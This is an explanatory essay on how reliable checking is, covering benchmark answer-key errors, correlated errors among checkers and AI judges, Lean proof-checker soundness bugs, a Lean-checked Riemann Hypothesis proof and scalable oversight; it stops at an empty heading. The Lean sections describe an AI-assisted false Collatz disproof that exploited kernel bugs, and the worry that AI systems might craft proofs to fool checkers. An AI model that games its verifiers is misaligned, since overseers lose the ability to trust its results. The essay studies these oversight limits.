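Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Estimates of its error rate vary a lot depending on who checks the answers and how. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes a check by FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. FutureHouse used human experts and an AI agent that searches the literature to examine all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that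 published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

One question asked what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that researchers have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that some chemists doubt it is noble. Scientists don't normally count it among the Earth's noble gases.

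The exam's organisers did their own checks, described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). In an audit of two batches of 200 questions, experts ultimately disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. After FutureHouse's criticism, the organisers reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and got about 18%. The rate on that set rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 30% may come from the rule for counting an error. FutureHouse compared the answers with published papers, while the organisers compared them with other experts' opinions, and both papers and experts can be wrong.

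For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They judged 668 sound as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle 689. Some revisions corrected only the explanation that came with the answer, and questions often went unsettled because the reviewers lacked the right specialist, so the 73% of questions in these two groups should not be read as the share with wrong answers.

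One question about a method of generating text asked how often a model would accept its own suggestions. The official answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, as the theory implies. Both answers are defensible because the question could be about either the algorithm or the machine running it.

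On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%, and other models improved by similar amounts. We would expect this if the old answers were wrong and the models had been right. But the reviewers had also used AI models to look for errors and suggest repairs, and human experts made the final decisions. If the experts accepted a mistake that several models share, those models are now marked correct for making it.

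### How selecting hard questions collects bad answers

The way people build hard benchmarks partly explains these error rates. Ríos traces the problem to a rule that a question could enter Humanity's Last Exam only if leading AI models failed it. The rule was meant to keep out easy questions, but it could also admit questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answered one of these correctly would be marked wrong.

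Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and a filter removes every question on which the models' answer matches the key. If the models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. Assume for simplicity that the models never give the same wrong answer as the key. Then all 50 bad questions also remain, and they make up 21% of the 240 left. The filter has raised the error rate from 5% to 21% without introducing any new errors. Better models would raise it further. If they correctly answered 95% of the sound questions, only 47 or 48 of those would remain, and more than half of the questions left would be bad.

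Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify the full accuracy of an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. The hardest questions take the longest to check, so reviewers could miss bad questions that a more careful review could remove.

The same effect is a reason to be cautious about the 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI audited the problems that a good model kept failing. Outside AI, when a strong student's answer to a hard exercise differs from the textbook's, the textbook's answer is more likely to be wrong than it is for exercises in general.

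### Passing the same check twice

The usual response to unreliable checking is to check again, which can work very well. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 claims are true, and that a checker passes every true claim and 5% of the false ones. After one check, the 100 true claims and 495 false ones pass, so a claim that passes has only a 17% chance of being true.

Suppose a second checker with the same error rate looks at every claim that passed. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, the second passes 5% of the 495 false claims, which is about 25. A claim that has passed both checks has an 80% chance of being true. After a third independent check, only about one false claim is left, and the chance rises to 99%.

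But suppose that 2% of the false claims (198) fool every checker, perhaps because the checkers all learned from textbooks with the same mistake. To keep each checker's overall false-accept rate at 5%, assume that the other 9,702 false claims pass each check independently about 3.1% of the time. The table compares the two cases.

| Checks passed | False claims left (independent errors) | Chance a passing claim is true | False claims left (2% fool everyone) | Chance a passing claim is true |
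|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495 | 16.8% | 495 | 16.8% |
| 2 | 25 | 80.2% | 207 | 32.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 98.8% | 198 | 33.5% |
| Any number | approaches 0 | approaches 100% | at least 198 | at most 33.6% |

With the shared weakness, a claim that has passed two checks has about a 33% chance of being true, and further checks can't raise that above about 34%. A claim that had passed a hundred checks would still probably be false, even though it would look extremely well supported.

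Mistakes that tend to fall on the same claims are called correlated errors. Testing the checkers separately won't reveal them, because in both cases each checker passes exactly 5% of false claims. Testing the second checker on known false claims that the first one passed can reveal them. If the errors are independent, the second checker will pass about 5% of those claims. In the example with the shared weakness, it would pass 207 of 495, or 42%.

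In such a case, a less accurate checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's can be more useful than any number of accurate ones who share the first checker's mistakes. Suppose that the first check leaves 495 false claims and 100 true ones, and that a second, independent checker passes 20% of the false claims and all of the true ones. That leaves 99 false claims and 100 true ones, so a claim that passes both checks has about a 50% chance of being true.

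Sally would face the same problem if she asked five colleagues about her car and they all looked out of the same window at the same grey hatchback. She would do better to ask one person walking past the lot, even someone with poor eyesight.

### Condorcet's jury

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to make large groups almost infallible. Suppose that an odd number n of jurors vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of:

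C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from n. If p is greater than ½, this probability rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101.

If p is less than ½, the theorem implies that adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right. When each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 jurors is right about 2% of the time. Most people's first thought on a hard question may well be wrong, and in that case a large vote is less reliable than asking one person.

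The theorem also assumes that jurors err independently, meaning that once we know the right answer, learning that one juror got it wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. Jurors can still tend to agree because they are all responding to the truth, but jurors who heard the same lying witness break the assumption. If misleading evidence fools every juror on 10% of questions, no jury, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time. The jury will be unanimous on those questions, so nobody can detect the error from the size of the majority.

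Unanimous agreement among reviewers can be weak evidence that their verdict is right. For 24 of the papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee unanimously wanted to accept the paper and the other unanimously wanted to reject it. Reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper with each other, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than three people reaching the same verdict alone. Discussion may still be worthwhile, since a reviewer who has found a real flaw can tell the others about it.

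### AI systems as judges

People increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers because it is quick and cheap. Asking one model the same question a hundred times does not give a hundred independent votes, since it may make the same mistake every time. Using a panel of models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than one would expect.

One reason is that different companies' models learn from much of the same material. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that one of its own models and models from Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original human bug fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. If the public material contains an error, all the models may have learned it.

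*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested this more directly by measuring how often models make the same mistakes. One of the judges, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded thousands of answers from each of 38 other models. The study found that AI judges tend to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. The study also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, a panel of the best models could make fewer errors than a panel of weaker ones, but the whole panel would miss a larger share of them.

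In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that, for this reason, using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. They predict that firms will be tempted to do so anyway, because human checking is slow and machine output keeps getting cheaper. The paper is economic theory, so it explains why companies might rely too much on such checks, but it doesn't measure how often the checks fail.

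AI reviewers can still be useful. The FrontierMath review found errors that expert mathematicians had missed when they wrote and vetted the problems. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, human engineers found more tests that checked too little than the AI agents did. In both cases a different kind of checker added information, which is consistent with the calculation for the careless but independent checker. Independence also matters for programs that check mathematical proofs, since two programs with the same bug can accept the same bad proof.

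### When the argument itself may be flawed

Sometimes every checker relies on the same argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider experts who calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The experts' figure is the probability of disaster *if their argument is sound*. The argument could rest on a wrong theory, apply the theory badly, or contain an arithmetic error.

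The formula is the one that corrected Hume's argument about Maurice and his sum:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that the experts argue for a risk of one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk of disaster is one in a thousand. Then:

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

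The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the experts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake. Even if they had argued that the risk was exactly zero, the total would still be one in a million. More generally, nobody who accepts these figures can be more confident that the disaster won't happen than:

1 − P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

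In this example that is 0.999999, which is very high confidence, but when the disaster would kill everyone, the difference between a one in a million chance and a one in a billion chance matters a lot.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as a test case. Some people had worried that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists had published no probability for this, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. With the same assumptions about flaws, replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ leaves the answer at one in a million, because nobody's reasoning about new physics is reliable enough for the smaller figure to make a difference.

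The physicists could fairly object to the assumptions. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and finding an arithmetic mistake in a safety report would not by itself make black holes more likely. If the risk given a flaw were also one in a billion, the total would be one in a billion. So the result depends on how dangerous the experiment would look to someone who had never seen the argument, which is hard to estimate. The chance of a flaw is somewhat easier to estimate, because people can check how often similar arguments have turned out to be wrong. One in a thousand seems optimistic for a long and novel argument, given how many errors FrontierMath's question writers and reviewers missed, although a report on whether an experiment could destroy the Earth presumably gets more scrutiny than a test question.

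A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk if it does not share the first one's flaws. Suppose it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, independently of the first, and the risk of disaster is one in a billion unless both arguments fail. The chance that both fail is one in a million, so the total risk is about two in a billion. But if both use the same physical theory, and that theory has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong in a way that ruins both, the total risk is about one in ten million, roughly fifty times higher.

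## How certain is a computer-checked proof that nobody can read?

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of computer code. Nobody, including Alpöge, has read all of it, but within a day a group of experts announced that they were fully confident it was correct.

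Mathematics is the most favourable case for this sort of confidence. The physicists who argued that the Large Hadron Collider was safe had to rely on measurements and on theories that might be wrong. A proof relies only on its axioms, or starting assumptions, and on rules for deriving each line from earlier ones. Its terms have exact definitions, and checking it does not require observing hidden facts or waiting for future events. Proofs are usually hard to check because they are long, and length is much less of an obstacle for a computer than for a person.

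### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which a computer checks every step of a formal proof. Mathematicians now mostly use one called Lean. Here is a complete Lean theorem, where ∧ means "and":

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement. For any two claims P and Q, if h is a proof of "P and Q", then "Q and P" is true. P might be "Sally's car is in the lot" and Q "Sally's car is grey". The second line is the proof. It takes the right-hand part of h, which proves Q, and the left-hand part, which proves P, and puts them together in the new order. If the author had forgotten to swap them, the result would be a proof of "P and Q", and Lean would reject it because it doesn't match the statement. (Lean has no opinion about where the car is.)

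Longer proofs work the same way, with software filling in routine steps. The kernel, a small part of the program, accepts or rejects each step. If the kernel works properly, it doesn't matter whether the rest of the software has bugs, or whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof.

The steps of a proof have to start from axioms, which are accepted without proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the company noze, lists the three axioms used by Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics. Roughly, they are that two statements count as equal if each implies the other, that we can pick an example of any kind of thing that exists, and that we can treat related things as the same. A simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so it would reveal whether an author had added the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom or left a step unproved using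 Lean's placeholder for unfinished work.

### Referees who were 99% sure

The Kepler conjecture shows why mathematicians wanted programs that check proofs. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that depended on large computer calculations. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and then said they were 99% sure it was correct.

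A credence of 0.99 is high by most standards but lower than mathematicians expect of a published theorem. Hales decided to have a computer check the proof instead. He announced the project in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014.

AI has made this kind of translation much faster. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that AI did this in 11 days.

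### Does the formal statement say what the problem says?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that this statement is the one people care about. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains this limit.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives an example of a theorem misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless Lean version makes this claim for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

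A mistake that makes the formal statement false is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. It is worse if the mistake makes the statement too easy to prove. For example, any claim about every even prime greater than 2 has a one-line proof, because there are no such primes.

An expert can usually compare a short statement with the original by reading it, but some statements depend on many definitions. In November 2026 a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the trickiest ones. He thinks the best evidence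 that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

That is reasonable evidence against many errors, because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false and so impossible to prove. But it is no evidence against an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

### The false proof that passed two checkers

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which lets it accept a proof of something false. A single soundness bug lets anyone prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

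The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number and halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. But the disproof was wrong, and de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains how it passed the checks.

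When Lean's kernel handled a certain kind of definition, it built a helper version and checked that. The helper version left out some parts of the original, so the kernel never checked them, and the false proof had an invalid expression in one of those parts. nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug meant it didn't check a name inside the expression, so the proof got past both checkers.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. The bug in Bailey's program had been fixed about a week earlier, but Kumar's proof had passed an older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. The release notes for the Lean fix, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, recommend that anyone worried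 about malicious proofs update both programs.

If two checkers have unrelated bugs, very few false proofs should get past both, provided nobody is choosing the proofs to fool them. A person or an AI system that is trying to fool both checkers can build a proof that exploits both bugs. An honest mathematician would almost certainly never have triggered the Lean bug, because it required sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the ordinary software that would have caught the error.

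A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of the design from Lean's kernel. This is a more familiar kind of correlated error, and using lean4lean as a second check would not have helped.

The Collatz bug was one of several that year. In March, people found soundness bugs in Rocq, another proof assistant, with AI help. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a soundness bug in Lean that Patrick Hulin found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before the Collatz case. In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel, in Lean's code for cutting up text. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof only a few lines long.

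How worrying this is depends partly on whether AI systems will cheat. Lean's manual tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. The same AI systems also help developers find and fix bugs.

### Checkers with their own proofs

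Breitner responded with a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own reliability. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that for any collection of theorems con-leche accepts, there is a structure made of sets in which all of them are true. A contradiction can't be true in any structure, so con-leche will never accept one.

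This rests on three assumptions. First, the set theory used in the proof must be consistent, meaning it never leads to a contradiction. Second, Lean's official kernel must have made no mistake when it checked the proof about con-leche. Third, the compiler and other software that turn con-leche into a running program must work properly.

To deal with the third, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both in the same way. But con-ron relies on con-leche's consistency proof, so an error in that proof could affect both.

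The second assumption looks like Roxanne testing her petrol gauge by reading the same gauge, but unlike hers, this test could have failed. If con-leche had contained a mistake like the one in the Collatz case, the attempt to prove that part correct should have stalled. De Moura says that finishing the similar proof for lean4lean would have exposed the Collatz bug.

Claude's involvement raises a different worry, because Claude also helped to find the Riemann proof that con-leche later checked. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* answers the general complaint about computers checking each other's work by pointing out that AI models are statistical, while Lean's kernel follows fixed rules. That distinction helps here too, because nobody has to trust Claude's judgement about con-leche if the kernel checked the proof. Bailey's nanoda was also in use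 before con-leche existed.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes information about the prime numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes below any size stays as close as possible to what a known formula predicts.

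Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of uncommented Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, which Mint (2026) quotes: "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct". The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative both endorsed it.

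Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also kept a public log of checks. The table shows the main results by 22 November.

| Check | Error it should catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People read Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis | A formal statement that means something else | It matches the classical hypothesis |
| Two tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition | A statement that someone had quietly weakened | Exact match |
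| Volunteers compiled the code, once in a sealed-off environment | Broken files, or a result that depends on one machine | No errors, and the same output |
| A command listed the axioms | Hidden assumptions and unproved steps | Only the three standard axioms |
| Lean's own checker went through all 175,187 files again | Steps that the surrounding software only made to look checked | Accepted |
| Four other kernels checked an exported copy | A bug in Lean's kernel alone | All four accepted |

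The first two checks were unusually easy. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge did not have to write his own. The exported copy in the last row contains no executable code, so it could not interfere with the programs checking it.

Alpöge also claimed a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which do for primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … what the zeta function does for all primes. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland's checks also covered this version, but the joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. Mathematicians often use "Generalised Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about many more functions than Dirichlet L-functions.

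Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but the Collatz case shows that the bugs could differ. Some of Alpöge's code also skips Lean's ordinary front-end checks, so for those parts the kernels are the only protection. A false proof would still have to get past Lean's kernel and four others, including two with a consistency proof.

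Some very long runs had not finished by 22 November, including those of Lean's official kernel on the full exported copy. Xataka reports that every kernel accepted the proof, but it is unclear whether that includes those runs. Maier knew of no check that had rejected the proof.

Mathematicians had also expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be true, and that expectation greatly affects how certain they can be after the check. Suppose someone starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of both the Riemann Hypothesis and the Collatz conjecture, and that Lean is 50 times more likely to accept a proof of a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis then raises the odds in its favour to 99 × 50 = 4,950 to 1. A disproof of Collatz lowers the odds in favour of the conjecture to 99/50, or about 2 to 1, so it is still probably true and it makes sense to look for a bug.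 The further checks in the table should raise the odds for Riemann well above 4,950 to 1.

By December nobody had reported an error in the proof, but the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for the problem. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. No journal had published a full account that people could read. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

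### When the announcement goes further than the proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that one of its AI models had written. Fewer than half came with any Lean code, so the papers as a group don't warrant the same confidence as the Riemann proof. Three of those without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

The Lean code doesn't always cover the main result. Xena counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them the code lacks even a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect the remaining code to fail, but when he wrote in November, nobody had systematically tested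 it.

Companies' announcements are harder to check than proofs. OpenAI said in October that its work included an existence proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another Clay prize problem. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the released code proves a weak kind of existence that the official problem description specifically excludes. Mathematicians similarly disagree about whether OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Lean has also checked, answers the original question, and no proof-checking kernel can settle either dispute.

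Many news outlets reported that a written version of the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's own note. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later apologised and said it was a joke. He also admitted that his Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

In principle, anyone can run the checks themselves instead of relying on other people's reports, but few people have the equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people will have to take the word of someone like him. But several strangers with no stake in the outcome can run the same check and compare results, as dozens did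 with the Riemann proof.

### What Gödel's second theorem does and doesn't imply

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent system of axioms can't prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Lean's logic is such a system, so the proof about con-leche has to assume that a set theory is consistent. Someone could prove this consistency from a stronger theory, but they would then have to assume that the stronger theory is consistent.

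The theorem gives no reason to suspect that Lean's logic is inconsistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would not be a useful test anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Such a proof would give about as much evidence as Roxanne's long list of matches between her gauge and itself.

More seriously, a weaker system can't be used to prove that a stronger one is consistent. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to justify reasoning about infinite sets using only simple reasoning about finite things, but Gödel's theorem is usually taken to show that he couldn't have succeeded. So nobody can show that Lean's logic is consistent without assuming something at least as doubtful. We rely instead on experience, since mathematicians have used similar axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

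The theorem also has nothing to do with programming mistakes. De Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was an error in the implementation, not in Lean's logic.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, consistency is nearly all we need. Maier notes that Alpöge's proof, combined with earlier work in Lean, also yields Robin's inequality. This says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the numbers that divide n is less than

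1.781 × n × ln(ln n)

where 1.781 is a rounded constant. For n = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880. Guy Robin proved that if the Riemann Hypothesis is false, some number breaks this rule.

If the Riemann Hypothesis is false, then some number breaks the rule, and a long but finite calculation would show it. Lean could check that calculation, so it would be possible to prove in Lean both that this number breaks the rule and that no number does, which is a contradiction. So if Lean's logic is consistent and the kernels checked the proof correctly, the hypothesis is true. Someone who doubts that infinite sets exist can still accept this argument, because it doesn't require Lean's axioms to be true.

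### Does anyone know that the Riemann Hypothesis is true?

Some mathematicians and philosophers feel that a proof nobody understands can't give anyone knowledge of a theorem. Descartes thought we are surest of a proof while we have its steps clearly in mind, and nobody can keep all the steps of a 17-million-line proof in mind.

Thomas Tymoczko raised this question in 1979 about the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with a computer. He argued that because no person could survey the whole proof, mathematicians were relying on the machine's reliability, which we learn about from experience. The same is true of the Riemann proof. Our grounds for believing it include facts about compilers and processors, and those grounds don't rule out every error, so nobody is certain of the Riemann Hypothesis in the strict sense. Maier quotes Sutherland's estimate, from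 *Scientific American*, that the chance of anything fishy is "approximately zero".

Long human proofs also depend on things we learn from experience, such as how often mathematicians make mistakes and how well they remember page 40 when they reach page 200. After four years of work on the Kepler proof, twelve experts were only 99% certain it was correct. If mathematicians could know only the theorems whose proofs they could survey themselves, they would know much less than they think. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes mathematics as so specialised that experts often struggle with the summaries of papers in other fields. They still rely on each other's results.

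Requiring only that somebody understand the proof would fit the way mathematicians rely on each other, but understanding is not a very reliable test of correctness. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked Lean users to check a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's. He presumably understood the proof better than anyone, but he wasn't completely sure it was correct. Spektrum reports that it was confirmed after half a year.

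On a fallibilist view, if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, I think the people who checked Alpöge's proof know that it is. Their method could have rejected the proof, and it very rarely accepts a false one. They are in a better position to know than Sally is when she looks at her car.

Mathematicians don't know *why* the theorem is true. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he noted that no human fully understands it yet. Mathematicians want to use the ideas in a proof on other problems, and a computer's confirmation that the proof is correct doesn't help much with that. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft explanation of some of the methods, and Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler.

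Someone who understands a proof can also check it in a different way, by asking whether the same method would prove something we know to be false, or by noticing that a definition isn't the one people meant. Human readers miss far more errors than a kernel does, but they tend to miss different ones.

A second proof that didn't use Lean at all would help for the same reason. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft of more than 900 pages that he wrote without AI. But thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the draft has a number of problems and is far from ready.

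## Can a weaker judge check the claims of a stronger AI system?

Lean's kernel is a small program, yet it could check a proof too long for anyone to read, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If answers to other hard questions are also much easier to check than to find, people may be able to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight.

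### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check the answer. Suppose an AI system says that C is the product of A and B, and Sally wants to check this:

1. She tosses a coin for each column of C and writes down the results as a list r of zeros and ones.
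2. She multiplies B by r, and then A by the result. This gives her A(Br), which equals (AB)r, without her having to work out AB.
3. She multiplies C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they are the same, C passes this round.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The AI system gives C the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50. Sally's two coins can land in four ways:

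| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

One round misses an error with probability at most ½, whatever the size of the matrices. If an entry in C is wrong, changing the coin for its column from 0 to 1, with the other coins fixed, changes A(Br) and Cr by different amounts in that entry's row. The two results therefore can't match in that row for both values of the coin, so at least one value exposes the error.

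A correct answer always passes. After 20 rounds with fresh coin flips, the chance of missing an error is at most (½)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For the large matrices, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

The false-accept rate is the same however cleverly someone chose the wrong answer, because Sally tosses the coins afterwards. A panel of human experts or AI judges can't guarantee this, since they may all make the same mistake. But the coin tosses must be unpredictable. If the AI system could have predicted that r would be (1, 0), it could have put any numbers in the second column and still passed the check.

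### Proofs, conversations and coin tosses

It takes some work to find out whether 8,633 is the product of two smaller numbers, but anyone told that 89 × 97 = 8,633 can check it with one multiplication. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Most computer scientists believe that some of these questions are far harder to answer than their proofs are to check, but nobody has proved this.

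Many questions don't seem to have short proofs. A written proof that White can force a win at chess, for instance, has to deal with every reply Black could make. By asking questions, a judge can sometimes check such a claim without reading a full proof.

Suppose Sally can't tell red from green, and a friend says that two of her pens, which look identical to her, are different colours. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then asks him whether she did. If the pens are the same colour, he can only guess, and he will guess right 20 times in a row less than once in a million tries. So Sally can get very good evidence of a difference that she can't see. (She has to assume that neither pen has a scratch he could recognise.)

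In an interactive proof, a quick judge with a coin checks an answer by questioning a prover who has unlimited ability but may be lying. The class of questions whose answers can be checked this way is called IP. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes who wins a version of chess on a very large board, if there is a reasonable limit on the number of moves. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that these two classes are the same, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

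The method turns the question into a claim about a sum with far too many terms to add up. In each round, the prover describes part of the sum with a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and the judge picks a random value of x and asks the prover to justify the result. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 values of x, so if the judge chooses from a billion values, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of giving the true result. Otherwise, the prover has to defend another false claim about a smaller sum, and the rounds continue until the judge can check the claim herself.

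This is of limited use for supervising AI because an honest prover may need an astronomical amount of time to answer, and because somebody has to write the question as an exact formula, which nobody has for questions such as whether a drug trial was well run.

### What no checker can do

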